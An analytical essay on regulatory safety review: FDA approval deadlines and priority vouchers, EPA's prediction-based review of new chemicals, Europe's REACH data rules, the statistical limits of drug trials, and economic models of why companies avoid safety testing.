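Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked for surges in approvals before calendar dates rather than user-fee dates, using data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. They found that December accounted for 18.64% of all approvals, compared with about 8.5% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also surged at month-ends and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reported hospitalisations,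 life-threatening incidents and deaths.

December comes early in the review of some drugs and late in the review of others, so the link between December approvals and harm is harder to explain by how difficult the applications were. Staff can still choose, well or badly, which files to clear before a holiday. But the study makes it more likely that rushing itself causes some harm, and removing the user-fee goals would not stop the rushing.

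The goal dates clearly changed when the FDA approves drugs. They probably also led to some mistakes that a less hurried review would have caught, but the size of that effect is unknown, and the sixfold or sevenfold figures for withdrawals are too uncertain to base policy on.

Carpenter proposed relying less on deadlines and hiring more reviewers. A deadline without extra funding can harm an agency's other work. In 2008 Andrew von Eschenbach, then the FDA's commissioner, complained that a new law gave the agency 180 days to answer certain petitions about generic drugs but no extra funds, so he would have to move people from other duties. In the Cato Institute's brief on their research, Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year. They also suggest a "holding tank", in which some drugs from the busiest periods would get a second look before final approval.

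### What patients gain from speed

Even if the goals cause some bad approvals, patients may be better off with them. The average time to approval fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. (The average can exceed the goal because rejected applications can be resubmitted and reviewed again.) Someone with a fatal disease can die waiting an extra 14 months for a drug. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, adds that strict approval standards reduce the number of new drugs in later years, because companies have less reason to develop them. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the goals may have done more good than harm.

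However, the goal dates account for only part of that benefit. The fees paid for more reviewers, who would have shortened the queue even without the dates. Fixing the rush before the goal date also would not mean going back to 33 months, so it is more useful to compare approving a drug at the goal date with taking a little longer over it.

In the corrected 2008 figures, about 15 of every 100 drugs approved near the deadline later had a severe problem, compared with about five of every 100 other drugs. Suppose the FDA held 100 near-deadline drugs for another two months and this prevented all ten extra problems, which is about the best possible result. That would be 200 months of delay in total, or 20 months for each problem avoided. If the average drug saves ten lives a month, 200 people would die for each problem avoided, and the delay would do more harm than good unless a typical problem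 kills more people than that. If most of the drugs are no better than what patients already take, the delay would do almost no harm.

Regulators should therefore hold some drugs but not all of them. A reviewer who can name an unanswered question about a drug with good alternatives should hold that drug for the two months. The goals allow one application in ten to run late, but staff have to be willing to use that allowance.

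The harm from a bad approval can also be very large. In the 2012 paper, each safety withdrawal was associated with nearly 30,000 additional adverse-event reports that involved a death. Such reports record a suspicion that the drug was responsible, not proof, and the paper does not attribute the deaths to deadlines. One of the AIDS activists who had campaigned hard for faster approval later regretted that toxic drugs had reached patients without rigorous evidence that they worked.

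### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced national priority vouchers, which promised a decision in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. To qualify, a product had to serve a national priority such as lower prices or domestic manufacturing. Each voucher covered one product, and companies could not sell their vouchers, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. The FDA also offered rolling review, in which it reads parts of an application as the company finishes them, so reviewers could begin before the official review clock started.

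BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reports that by March 2026 the FDA had approved four products under the programme, all within two months, and rejected one. One of the four was a combination of Tecvayli and Darzalex for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The combination had cut the risk of death by 54% in a late-stage trial, and getting a treatment like that to patients eight months sooner is a large benefit.

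But the FDA was already familiar with many of the products it was approving. The first approval was for Augmentin XR, an antibiotic that the agency had originally approved in 2002. Another was for a higher dose of semaglutide, the active ingredient in the obesity drug Wegovy, and Tecvayli was also already on sale. Fast decisions on such products are weak evidence of whether the FDA can review an unfamiliar drug in two months. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School thinks it cannot, and told the Associated Press that a review that short "just does not have scientific precedent".

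The same report, The Independent's *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*, describes how senior officials pressed reviewers in January 2026 for a quick decision on an obesity pill. Staff working on the pill heard that they could skip certain regulatory steps. The FDA delayed its reviews of at least two other drugs, partly because of safety concerns, which included the death of a patient taking one of them. A government spokesman said that the programme put "gold standard scientific review" first.

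Besides shortening reviews, the vouchers gave political appointees a larger role in decisions normally made by career scientists and their supervisors. The White House also announced vouchers alongside price cuts by the same companies. If voucher drugs later cause more harm than others, it will be hard to tell whether speed, political pressure or the choice of drugs was responsible.

The FDA had awarded 22 vouchers by the time Makary left in May 2026, and it has awarded none since. In November, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency had quietly shelved the programme, though the health department said the pilot was continuing. The FDA also seems to have stopped publishing its complete response letters, which had let outsiders see why it rejected drugs.

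The first voucher approval came in December 2025. Downing and colleagues followed the drugs they studied for a median of 11.7 years. If the voucher drugs need similar follow-up, their safety record will not be clear until the late 2030s.

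## Whether the submitted data answers the safety question: chemicals and drugs

Even with unlimited time, a reviewer can reach the wrong answer if the developer submitted the wrong studies. In the solvent example, no study covered breathing small amounts for years.

Five questions expose most gaps of this kind:

- Did the developer test the same product that it will sell?
- Did it test the same kind of people who will use the product or come into contact with it?
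- Was the exposure the same, by the same route and at a similar dose?
- Did the study run long enough for the harm to appear?
- Did the researchers measure the harm itself, or only something that usually goes with it?

A study that fails part of this test of fit may still be useful. If a solvent scars the livers of rats, it may also harm workers. But the reviewer has to extrapolate from the study to real exposures, and each step adds some doubt. If the company fed a purified batch to rats for 28 days, the reviewer has to allow for differences in impurities, species, route and length of exposure before drawing conclusions about a worker who breathes the commercial product for ten years.

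### What a premanufacture notice contains

Most of a notice describes the chemical and the company's plans for it, including the details EPA requires about the production process and impurities. Only the test data is direct evidence of what the chemical does to living things, and that part can lawfully be empty because the company normally does not have to run new tests.

| Test of fit | What the notice provides | What is often missing |
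|---|---|---|
| Same product | Identity, structure, byproducts and impurities | Tests of the substance as sold |
| Same people | Expected human exposure | Evidence on customers and people living near the plant |
| Same exposure | Planned volume, uses and releases | Uses and volumes that the company adopts later |
| Long enough | Any long study the company already has | A long study |
| The harm itself | Any health data the company already has | Health data of any kind |

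In 2005 EPA estimated that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data, and that most contained no test data, according to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005). An undated analysis by the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, puts the share of notices with no test data at 67%, with no health data at 85% and with no data on toxicity to wildlife at more than 95%.

These figures describe the old law, and companies may submit more now. But the Environmental Defense Fund examined some of EPA's early decisions under the 2016 amendments and found that essentially all the information on hazard and exposure was predicted rather than measured. Some tests take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, as GAO noted, so a company saves time and money by filing without them.

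The exposure information has a different weakness because it is a forecast. Suppose the company tells EPA that it will make ten tonnes of solvent a year for use in sealed machines, but three years later it sells 500 tonnes in spray cans. In 2005 the company could do this without telling EPA, unless EPA had restricted the chemical or issued a rule defining spray cans as a "significant new use". GAO found that EPA issued such rules for only a small percentage of new chemicals.

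Congress partly closed this gap in 2016. EPA must now consider uses that are "reasonably foreseen" as well as those the company intends, so reviewers must take spray cans into account if they can foresee that use. They still need to know how people use such products. Marrapese, Watson and Amick review the amended law largely favourably in *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished*, but they also want EPA to get data on use and exposure sooner.

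### Predicting toxicity from similar molecules

EPA prefers test data on the chemical itself, then data on similar chemicals, then the output of computer models, according to JD Supra's *EPA Holds Meeting on TSCA New Chemicals*. It receives about 500 submissions a year. Most of them probably lack test data on the chemical itself, so EPA usually has to predict the chemical's safety from similar chemicals or models.

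The main method is read-across, which EPA has used extensively for decades (Patlewicz, Lizarraga and colleagues, 2019, *Exploring Current Read-across Applications and Needs Among Selected U.S. Federal Agencies*). The reviewer looks for well-tested chemicals that resemble the new one in structure and in how they act in the body, and assumes that the new one will have similar effects. *Guidance on the use of read‐across for chemical safety assessment* distinguishes two versions. In the analogue approach, the reviewer compares the new chemical with one or a few close relatives. In the category approach, the reviewer looks for a trend across a whole group, such as toxicity that rises with the length of a carbon chain, and uses it to estimate the value for the new chemical.

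For the solvent, a reviewer might find three tested chemicals with the same reactive group. If two of them damaged rats' livers, the reviewer would treat the solvent as a likely liver hazard and use the doses from those studies to estimate a safe level for workers. If no tested chemical is similar enough, a statistical model can estimate toxicity from features of the molecule, using patterns its builders found among hundreds of tested chemicals.

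Similar molecules usually behave similarly, but there are dangerous exceptions. Hexane is an industrial solvent with six carbon atoms. Workers who breathe enough of it over months can lose feeling in their hands and feet, because the body turns it into a compound that damages nerves. Pentane has five carbon atoms and heptane has seven, and neither has a comparable effect. A reviewer with good data on pentane and heptane but none on hexane would probably have predicted that hexane was fairly safe for the nerves.

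Rules of thumb can fail in the same way. EPA has assumed that chemicals with a molecular weight above 1,000 are too large for living things to absorb. Environmental Defense Fund's *Comments on the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Collaborative Research Program* (2022) cites a counterexample, a flame retardant with a molecular weight of 1,364 that researchers found in gulls' eggs.

Read-across also needs well-tested chemicals for comparison, and *A Scheme for the Assessment and Definition of Tolerable Uncertainty in Read-Across* describes a known shortage of them. New chemicals submitted without tests do little to relieve this shortage. EPA officials told GAO that companies may hold unpublished studies showing that a chemical is harmless, and that access to these studies would also make the models more accurate.

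### How accurate the predictions are

In the *U.S. EPA/EC Joint Project on the Evaluation of (Quantitative) Structure Activity Relationships* (1993), EPA and the European Commission compared EPA's predictions with test results for 144 new chemicals. Companies had notified European authorities of these chemicals under a law that required a basic set of tests. EPA's screening team predicted the chemicals' properties from their structure.

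| Property | Predictions that agreed with the tests |
|---|---|
| Damage to genes | 94% |
| Breakdown in the environment | 93% |
| Short-term effects, such as irritation or death from one dose | 78–88% |
| Short-term toxicity to fish (within a factor of ten) | 82% |
| Short-term toxicity to water fleas (within a factor of ten) | 71% |
| Solubility in water (within a factor of ten) | 68% |
| Vapour pressure (within a factor of ten) | 63% |
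| General toxicity over 28 days | 57% |

The 94% figure for gene damage favors EPA. EPA and the tests disagreed on 21 chemicals at first, which would give 85%. The 94% seems to count 12 of these as correct because EPA, which had called them hazardous, suspected that the tests had missed a real effect.

General toxicity, meaning damage to organs such as the liver from repeated doses, matters most for the solvent, and EPA's predictions had their worst result there. EPA rated each chemical on a five-step scale from "low" to "high" concern. Its rating was too low for about 30% of the chemicals and too high for 14%. For 27%, EPA predicted "low" concern and the test supported a higher rating. Most of the underestimates were by a single step, often from "low-moderate" to "low". EPA still concluded that it should be cautious with these predictions and consider requiring a repeated-dose test wherever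 it expected exposure to be moderate or higher.

Twelve years later, EPA officials told GAO that their models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a hazard. Charles Auer, the head of EPA's chemicals office, made the same argument in *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation*. The 1993 results support him on fish, where overestimates were somewhat more common than underestimates, but on general toxicity underestimates were more common. Adding the other health effects that EPA had predicted improved the overall match to 78%, but underestimates still outnumbered overestimates by 19% to 4%.

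A model can also underestimate exposure even when its assumptions are cautious. The Environmental Defense Fund describes exposure models that assume high values for the routes they cover but leave out a route entirely, such as vapour settling on the skin. For some chemicals, the omitted route may account for more exposure than the high values add.

EPA's better argument is that screening only has to pick out the chemicals that deserve a closer look, so it doesn't need to be exact. In 2005, about 20% of notices went on to a full review, which may correct the mistake if EPA has wrongly rated a chemical as worrying. The weakness is that when EPA wrongly rates a chemical as safe, the review ends, and nobody at EPA has much reason to look again until people fall ill.

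Tests can miss harms too. The European set of tests did not cover effects on fertility, unborn children or the nervous system, and its 28-day study was too short to show whether a chemical causes cancer. EPA predicted at least one effect outside the scope of the tests for 66 of 143 chemicals. European officials called this "a considerable source of disquiet" in their part of EPA's 1993 report. For such effects, a prediction from a similar molecule may be more useful than a well-run test for a different effect.

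GAO concluded in 2005 that EPA's reviews gave only "limited assurance" that it would find a new chemical's risks before the chemical went on sale. GAO noted that nobody had validated the models' overall accuracy for regulatory use. A 2001 study by PPG Industries, a paint and chemicals company, found that the models predicted polymers' toxicity to trout very well but were wrong about their toxicity to algae in about a quarter of cases.

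Predictions also depend on the reviewer, who has to decide which molecules are similar enough to compare. The EPA Office of Inspector General's audit *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023) found that the New Chemicals Division had no final written procedures for assessing hazard and exposure. Without them, two reviewers could compare the same solvent with different chemicals and reach different conclusions. Until September 2021, the division's record systems also did not track edits to assessments, so it was hard to see who had changed a conclusion or why.

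The auditors blamed a staff shortage for the late reviews and the unwritten guidance. They did not set out to examine whether particular decisions were wrong, and did not find that any were. EPA agreed to all four of their recommendations.

### Needing evidence to demand evidence

When a study is missing, EPA can require the company to run it, but this was hard before 2016. EPA had to find that the existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies would make it in substantial quantities and people or the environment might have substantial exposure to it.

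The first alternative was nearly circular, because EPA needed some evidence of danger to justify the tests that would have provided such evidence. The chemicals nobody knew anything about were therefore the hardest to investigate. The second alternative avoided this problem because EPA could rely on quantities and exposure, but it did not help with dangerous chemicals made in small amounts. EPA also had to issue a formal rule, backed by enough evidence to survive a court challenge.

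GAO reported that by 2005 EPA had used this power for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on sale when it began reviewing chemicals in 1979. From 1998 EPA asked companies to supply data voluntarily instead. They agreed to provide basic data on about 2,800 chemicals made or imported in large volumes, but would not do so for another 300.

The 2016 amendments removed most of the legal difficulty for new chemicals. EPA can now restrict a chemical or order tests for a review because information is missing, even without any sign of risk or large production. An order restricting a new chemical can also require testing as a condition, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General.

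EPA told only 13 companies to produce more information before selling a chemical, which suggests that it has been slow to use these powers to fill gaps before sale. That number may understate the testing it required, because some chemicals it allowed with restrictions may have come with a duty to test later. But restrictions are the easier choice for an agency that is already late. EPA can write an order requiring gloves and ventilation within weeks, while an animal study can take more than a year. Gloves and ventilation protect workers even from an unidentified hazard, if it is a kind they can stop and employers follow the rules.

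Much now depends on what EPA counts as sufficient information. The Environmental Defense Fund asked in 2022 whether a single result from a newer non-animal method, covering one health effect, would be enough. If EPA accepts a computer prediction as sufficient, it never has to find that information is lacking. *Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) Implementation*, which urges EPA to use its testing powers more, warns that the newer methods are poor at identifying long-term effects, including damage to the immune system and the developing brain.

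There is a good case against requiring full testing of every new chemical. If a full set of animal studies costs $500,000 and a new chemical would earn its maker $100,000 a year, the company will drop the chemical, and its customers will keep using what they use now. Most animals used in universal testing would die in tests that confirmed a chemical was low-risk. EPA's 1993 suggestion to require a repeated-dose test when exposure is moderate or higher still looks like a sensible compromise, because the money would go to testing the chemicals for which a wrong prediction would hurt the most people.

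EPA can also use one set of tests to judge many chemicals. To plan test orders for PFAS, a large family of very persistent chemicals, it divided them into categories and chose chemicals to test from more than 20 of the categories. It could then use read-across to apply the results to untested chemicals in the same categories. This would work well if chemicals in the same category have similar effects, but the hexane example shows that they can differ.

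### The European data requirement

European law requires companies to produce the evidence from the start. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, has a rule headed "No data, no market". Under it, a company may not make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year unless it has registered the substance with the required data.

In 1981, years before REACH, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommended that its members require a minimum set of test data before a new chemical goes on sale, according to EPA's 1993 report. Europe adopted such a set, but the United States relied on predictions.

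European officials kept most of the tests even after the joint study showed how well some of the predictions worked. They explained that twelve national authorities ran the European system and would judge similar molecules inconsistently, whereas experts who had worked together for years in one American agency might judge them well. The models also mostly dealt with pure substances, while European law covered substances as sold, including impurities. A prediction could therefore be right for the pure substance and still fail the "same product" part of the test of fit.

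The officials considered a compromise under which a prediction could place a chemical in a danger category but not keep it out of one. A company that disagreed with a prediction of danger would have had to test the chemical. This would have dealt with the problem of underestimates, because a falsely reassuring prediction would have had no effect.

In practice the contrast with the United States is less sharp than the slogan suggests, because European companies also use predictions. REACH dossiers for chemicals in larger volumes include studies of repeated doses, reproduction and development before birth, but companies can fill gaps with other evidence. For repeated-dose toxicity, their preferred way to do so is read-across, which predicts a chemical's effects from data on a similar one, according to *Integration of new approach methods for the assessment of data poor chemicals*. The company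 has to find the similar chemical and justify the comparison, whereas in the United States that work often falls to EPA.

The requirements also rise with volume. At five tonnes a year, the solvent would need no repeated-dose study. At ten tonnes it would normally need a 28-day study, and at 100 tonnes a 90-day one. The company may begin production three weeks after it files unless the European Chemicals Agency objects, and by then the agency has checked only that the dossier is complete. The company submits a testing proposal before it runs the longer animal studies, and it can sell the chemical while it waits for permission and runs them. A worker could therefore breathe the solvent for some years before anyone had results from a 90-day study.

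Regulators learn little from a data requirement about the products it exempts. Before REACH, Europe required the basic tests only for chemicals that were new to the market. The Danish EPA (2001) reported that when the European Commission looked at industrial chemicals already in use, it found the minimum information for a risk assessment for only 14% of them and no toxicity data for 21%.

### What a drug trial can rule out

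Drug companies have to produce far more evidence than chemical companies, and that evidence answers the safety question far better. The company tests the drug it will sell, in people who have the disease, at the dose doctors will prescribe. The remaining gaps usually concern how many patients took the drug, for how long, and how closely they resemble the patients who will take it later.

A drug can cause liver failure even if none of the 3,000 patients in its trial develops it. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that a trial of *n* patients contains no cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, even a flawless trial of 3,000 patients has a 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of finding no cases.

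By statisticians' rule of three, if a trial of *n* patients finds no cases, the highest rate compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by *n*. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) With 3,000 patients, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, as many as 1,000 could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trial. The true number may well be zero, but regulators can't tell from the trial.

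Many drugs reach the market after being tested in fewer patients than that, especially over long periods. An international guideline that the FDA follows suggests testing about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year, if the drug will be taken for years for a condition that isn't life-threatening. If none of the 1,500 people experiences a particular harm, its true rate could still be 1 in 500. If a harm appears only after a year of treatment and none of the 100 long-term patients experiences it, its true rate could still be 3%.

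The rule of three applies to harms that hardly ever happen without the drug. A small increase in a common harm is harder to detect. Suppose 1% of patients with a certain disease have a heart attack each year, and a drug raises this to 1.4%. In a one-year trial with 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, the company should expect about 21 heart attacks in the first group and 15 in the second. A difference of six could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the company would need a trial of about 23,000 patients. Yet if a million people with the disease took the drug for a year, it would cause 4,000 heart attacks, four times as many as the cases in the liver example.

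The trial may also have left out the patients most at risk. Companies often exclude people who are very old, pregnant, or ill with several diseases, because their other conditions make the results harder to interpret. Doctors will still prescribe the drug to some of these people, and a larger trial with the same exclusions would not show what happens to them.

### Blood sugar and heart attacks

Companies can make trials smaller and faster by measuring a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. A trial of a blood-pressure drug, for example, can measure blood pressure in weeks, whereas counting strokes would take years.

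Such substitute measures sometimes work very well. HIV drugs that keep the amount of virus in the blood low also prevent AIDS and death, so the FDA can approve new ones quickly based on virus levels. But substitute measures can also mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack survivors encainide or flecainide, two drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. A large American trial then enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, which means the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

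Rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, is a harder case. The FDA approved it for type 2 diabetes in May 1999 because it lowered blood sugar. This measure was reasonable because high blood sugar damages small blood vessels, and a large British trial had shown in 1998 that controlling it reduced that damage, mainly in the eyes. But the trial left uncertain whether lowering blood sugar prevented heart attacks, and heart disease kills most people with type 2 diabetes. Rosiglitazone also raised "bad" cholesterol and made some patients retain fluid, both of which could harm the heart even if the drug controlled blood sugar well.

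In 2007, eight years after rosiglitazone went on sale, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski of the Cleveland Clinic combined the results of 42 trials of the drug, covering about 28,000 patients. The odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 98%. The odds of death from heart disease and related causes were 64% higher, but the confidence interval for that estimate just included no effect.

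The analysis had serious weaknesses. Most of the trials had been designed to measure blood sugar, so their investigators had not checked heart attacks carefully or consistently. There were only about 160 heart attacks in all, and other statisticians found that the result was no longer statistically significant when they combined the trials differently. One would expect such problems when researchers use data from companies' blood sugar trials to assess heart risk.

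A trial that did address the question was already under way. European regulators had asked for it when they approved the drug in 2000. It followed 4,447 patients for an average of five and a half years. In the results reported in 2009, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 on older drugs had died of heart or circulatory problems or gone to hospital with them. But heart failure was about twice as common on rosiglitazone.

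For heart attacks alone, the trial's best estimate was a 14% increase, and the 95% range ran from a 20% reduction to a 63% increase. Nissen and Wolski's estimate of a 43% increase lies inside that range. People who thought the drug safe and people who thought it dangerous both cited the trial. Patients and doctors also knew who was taking which drug, and this might have affected how they reported symptoms.

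In September 2010 the FDA restricted rosiglitazone to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other drugs, and European regulators suspended it. The FDA then required an independent group at Duke University to re-examine the records of the long trial. The group's results were close to the original ones, and in 2013 the FDA decided to lift most of its restrictions. Few doctors went back to prescribing the drug, since they had alternatives whose safety was less in doubt.

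So the 2007 alarm about heart attacks may have been largely mistaken, though the increase in heart failure is well established. That reappraisal came fourteen years after approval. The FDA could have shortened the argument by requiring a large trial of heart outcomes near the start. The trial would have taken the company several years and a great deal of money, and patients would have faced some delay or a period of restricted use.

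In December 2008 the FDA decided that before a new diabetes drug could be approved, the company had to show with 95% confidence that the drug did not raise the risk of heart attacks, strokes and related deaths by more than 80%. After approval, the company had to show with the same confidence that the increase was no more than 30%. If a drug does not raise the risk at all, meeting the first standard takes about 120 such events and meeting the second takes about 610. If 2% of patients have an event each year, a trial has to follow about 10,000 patients for three years to record 610 events.

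These trials found effects that measuring blood sugar could not have revealed. In 2013 one linked saxagliptin to more hospital admissions for heart failure. In 2015 another found that empagliflozin cut deaths from heart and circulatory disease by 38%, which its modest effect on blood sugar gave no reason to expect. None of the trials found that a drug caused more heart attacks. In 2020 the FDA proposed to drop the fixed limits and instead ask for longer studies in more patients, including minimum numbers who were over 65 or already had heart or kidney disease.

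## Why developers may choose not to test

A company that suspects a problem with its product can often avoid confirming it by not running a study. In theory this helps the company little, because customers and regulators can take the missing study as a sign of a problem.

### Why silence should give a company away

Suppose four companies sell solvents that look alike, and each has tested its own. A drum does the buyer $10, $20, $30 or $40 of harm on average, depending on the brand. A company can prove its figure by publishing its test result, and it can't publish a false result. Buyers will pay a dollar less for a drum for each dollar of harm they expect from it.

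If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average harm of $25 from every brand. The makers of the solvents that do $10 and $20 of harm can then charge more by publishing. Buyers now expect $35 of harm from the two silent brands, so the maker of the $30 solvent publishes too. Buyers can then infer that the one remaining silent brand is the most harmful, at $40.

Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) set out a version of the argument, and Paul Milgrom published another the same year. If unravelling worked in practice, a regulator could assume the worst of any company that sent no data, and the safer companies would hurry to send theirs.

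The argument assumes that every company knows how dangerous its product is. Suppose four more companies enter the market without testing. Each of their solvents is equally likely to be any of the four kinds, so each has an expected harm of $25. Buyers can't tell whether a company that discloses nothing has bad results or hasn't tested.

Once the companies whose solvents cause $10 and $20 of harm a drum have published their results, six companies are still silent, and their solvents cause about $28.33 of harm a drum on average. The company with the $30 solvent now earns $1.67 a drum more by staying silent than by publishing, and the company with the $40 solvent earns $11.67 more. The companies that didn't test lose, because buyers mark their solvents down by $3.33 a drum more than the risk justifies.

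Unravelling fails for this reason in Polinsky and Shavell's model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). Companies that have not tested would like to prove that they have no results to hide, but this is hard to do. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor could not discover whether a company holds test results, whereas a government can issue subpoenas and question people under oath.

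EPA faces the same difficulty with premanufacture notices. When most notices contain no health data, EPA can infer very little about a company from a missing study.

### How a duty to disclose can reduce testing

An obvious remedy is to make companies disclose whatever they know. In the example, this would immediately expose the $30 and $40 solvents, but it would also change the value of testing.

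Suppose a test costs the equivalent of $5 a drum for half the companies and $10 for the other half. If disclosure is voluntary, a company that finds it has the $10 solvent earns $18.33 a drum more by publishing than by staying silent. With the $20 solvent it earns $8.33 more. With either of the others it stays silent, so the result gains it nothing. The average gain from testing is $6.67, so only the companies with the $5 test run it.

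If disclosure is compulsory, buyers know that a silent company has not tested, and they expect $25 of harm. A company that tests gains $15 or $5 a drum if the result is good and loses $5 or $15 if it is bad. On average it gains nothing, so no company pays for a test. Buyers then learn nothing about the eight solvents, whereas under voluntary disclosure they learned about two.

Polinsky and Shavell prove a more general version. Let π(h) be a company's profit when its product does harm *h*. If the company must disclose its test results, a test is worth E[π(h)] − π(E[h]) to it, which is its average profit if it learns the harm minus its profit if everyone assumes average harm. This is more than zero in their model because a company that knows the harm can set a better price. A test is worth even more when disclosure is voluntary. The company can then hide a bad result, but if it doesn't test,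 it has to sell at a discount because buyers suspect it of hiding one.

Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that decides between them. They do not recommend abolishing disclosure duties. Voluntary disclosure is better only if the extra favorable results it produces are worth more than the unfavorable results companies hide. That condition is hard to meet in safety regulation, because the hidden results concern the products most likely to injure people.

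Other economic models differ on the effect of disclosure rules. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to gather information, and that sellers should have to disclose. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* replies that a duty to disclose is ideal only if buyers and sellers know equally little before anyone investigates. Developers seldom meet that condition, because a chemist may have private doubts about a solvent long before the company decides whether to test it.

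Harsher penalties for withholding information may not help either. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who must pay damages if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught goes up, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has said nothing.

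All these models leave the decision to test with the seller. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the government could perfectly control how much companies test, requiring disclosure would no longer discourage testing, and the government should require it.

### Liability for harm that nobody has studied

The threat of lawsuits gives companies another reason to test. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful, so learning of a danger early lets it avoid a large bill. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) found that this rule leads companies to gather the right amount of information. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports that Shavell's result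 for negligence depends partly on whether a court considers the decision to investigate as well as the care taken afterwards.

Polinsky and Shavell are less optimistic about strict liability, because in their model a company with some control over its price cannot capture all the benefit that information brings to its customers. They calculate that if the company has a duty to disclose but no liability, and demand for its product is linear, a test is worth exactly half as much to the company as to society. The company would therefore refuse to spend $600,000 on a test worth $1 million to society.

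Strict liability also works only if the company pays for the harm. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that makers of toxic products often avoid paying. American courts require a victim to show that the product more likely than not caused the illness, which takes scientific studies. If the manufacturer has run none, the victim usually has none to cite, and the manufacturer gains what Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

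Victims cannot easily do the missing tests themselves, and the government does few of them. By 1987 federal programmes had run animal cancer tests on only 308 substances, and each test took six to eight years. By 1996 such tests cost $2 million to $4 million each.

Wagner accepts that some questions cannot practically be tested. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would need three million exposed animals and three million unexposed ones. But a few short laboratory tests can show whether a chemical is likely to be a serious hazard. She objects that courts hold the victim responsible when either kind of evidence is missing, even though the manufacturer could easily have run the short tests.

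Testing can also hurt a company, because a bad result gives victims evidence they lacked. Some courts excuse a company whose research was as good as the science of the time allowed, but companies can't count on that defence. New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted it in a drug case in 1984 and rejected it in an asbestos case two years later.

Wagner's argument applies mainly to harms that appear late and have many possible causes. A worker whose skin blisters an hour after touching a solvent can easily identify the cause, so the manufacturer has good reason to test for skin burns. It has much less reason to find out whether ten years of breathing the vapour damages the liver, because heavy drinking can do that too. Wagner says Shavell wrongly assumed that victims have other sources of information. She seems right about slow diseases, but Shavell's result remains useful for injuries that victims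 can trace.

Insurance further weakens the incentive to test. A company that has not investigated its product can buy cover at a price based on the average risk. If it learns that the product is dangerous, its insurance may cost more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that a company that dislikes risk may therefore prefer not to know, even if the information is free. Insurers can restore some of the incentive by raising premiums after claims.

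It is harder to show how often companies skip tests deliberately. In 1984 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, estimated that about 80% of the 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals in commerce had no toxicity data. Wagner thinks such figures confirm that manufacturers choose ignorance. But companies may also have thought their chemicals were harmless, or hoped that a rival making the same chemical would pay for the test. A study of nine companies by George Eads and Peter Reuter suggested that officials can mistakenly assume that someone else in the firm has done the safety tests.

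The council found that companies had tested chemicals made in quantities of at least a million pounds a year no more often than other chemicals. This counts against the most innocent explanation for the lack of testing, that most chemicals earn too little to justify a test.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company can earn a profit of 100 by selling a new solvent, which has a 20% chance of being harmful. A test costs 2 and is always accurate, and a finding of harm blocks the sale. If the company sells a harmful solvent and victims trace the harm to it, the company must pay 150.

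A company that tests pays 2 for the test and has an 80% chance of earning 100, so testing is worth 0.8 × 100 − 2 = 78. A company that does not test earns 100 for certain, but has a 20% chance of causing harm for which it may have to pay victims 150. If victims trace the harm to the company 30% of the time, the expected payment is 0.2 × 0.3 × 150 = 9, and not testing is worth 91. If they always trace it, the expected payment is 30, and not testing is worth 70.

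To put this in general terms, let *V* be the profit from sale, *p* the chance that the product is harmful and *c* the cost of the test. Let *L* be the payment if victims trace the harm, and *q* the chance that they do. Testing is worth (1 − p)V − c, and not testing is worth V − pqL. Testing is therefore the better choice for the company when

p(qL − V) > c.

A company that discovers its product is harmful avoids an expected payment of qL but gives up the profit V. If victims trace the harm 30% of the time, qL is 45 and V is 100. Testing would be worth 80 to the company even if the test were free, and not testing would be worth 91. Making tests cheaper therefore would not persuade the company to test. Victims would have to trace the harm about 73% of the time for the company to want to pay for the test.

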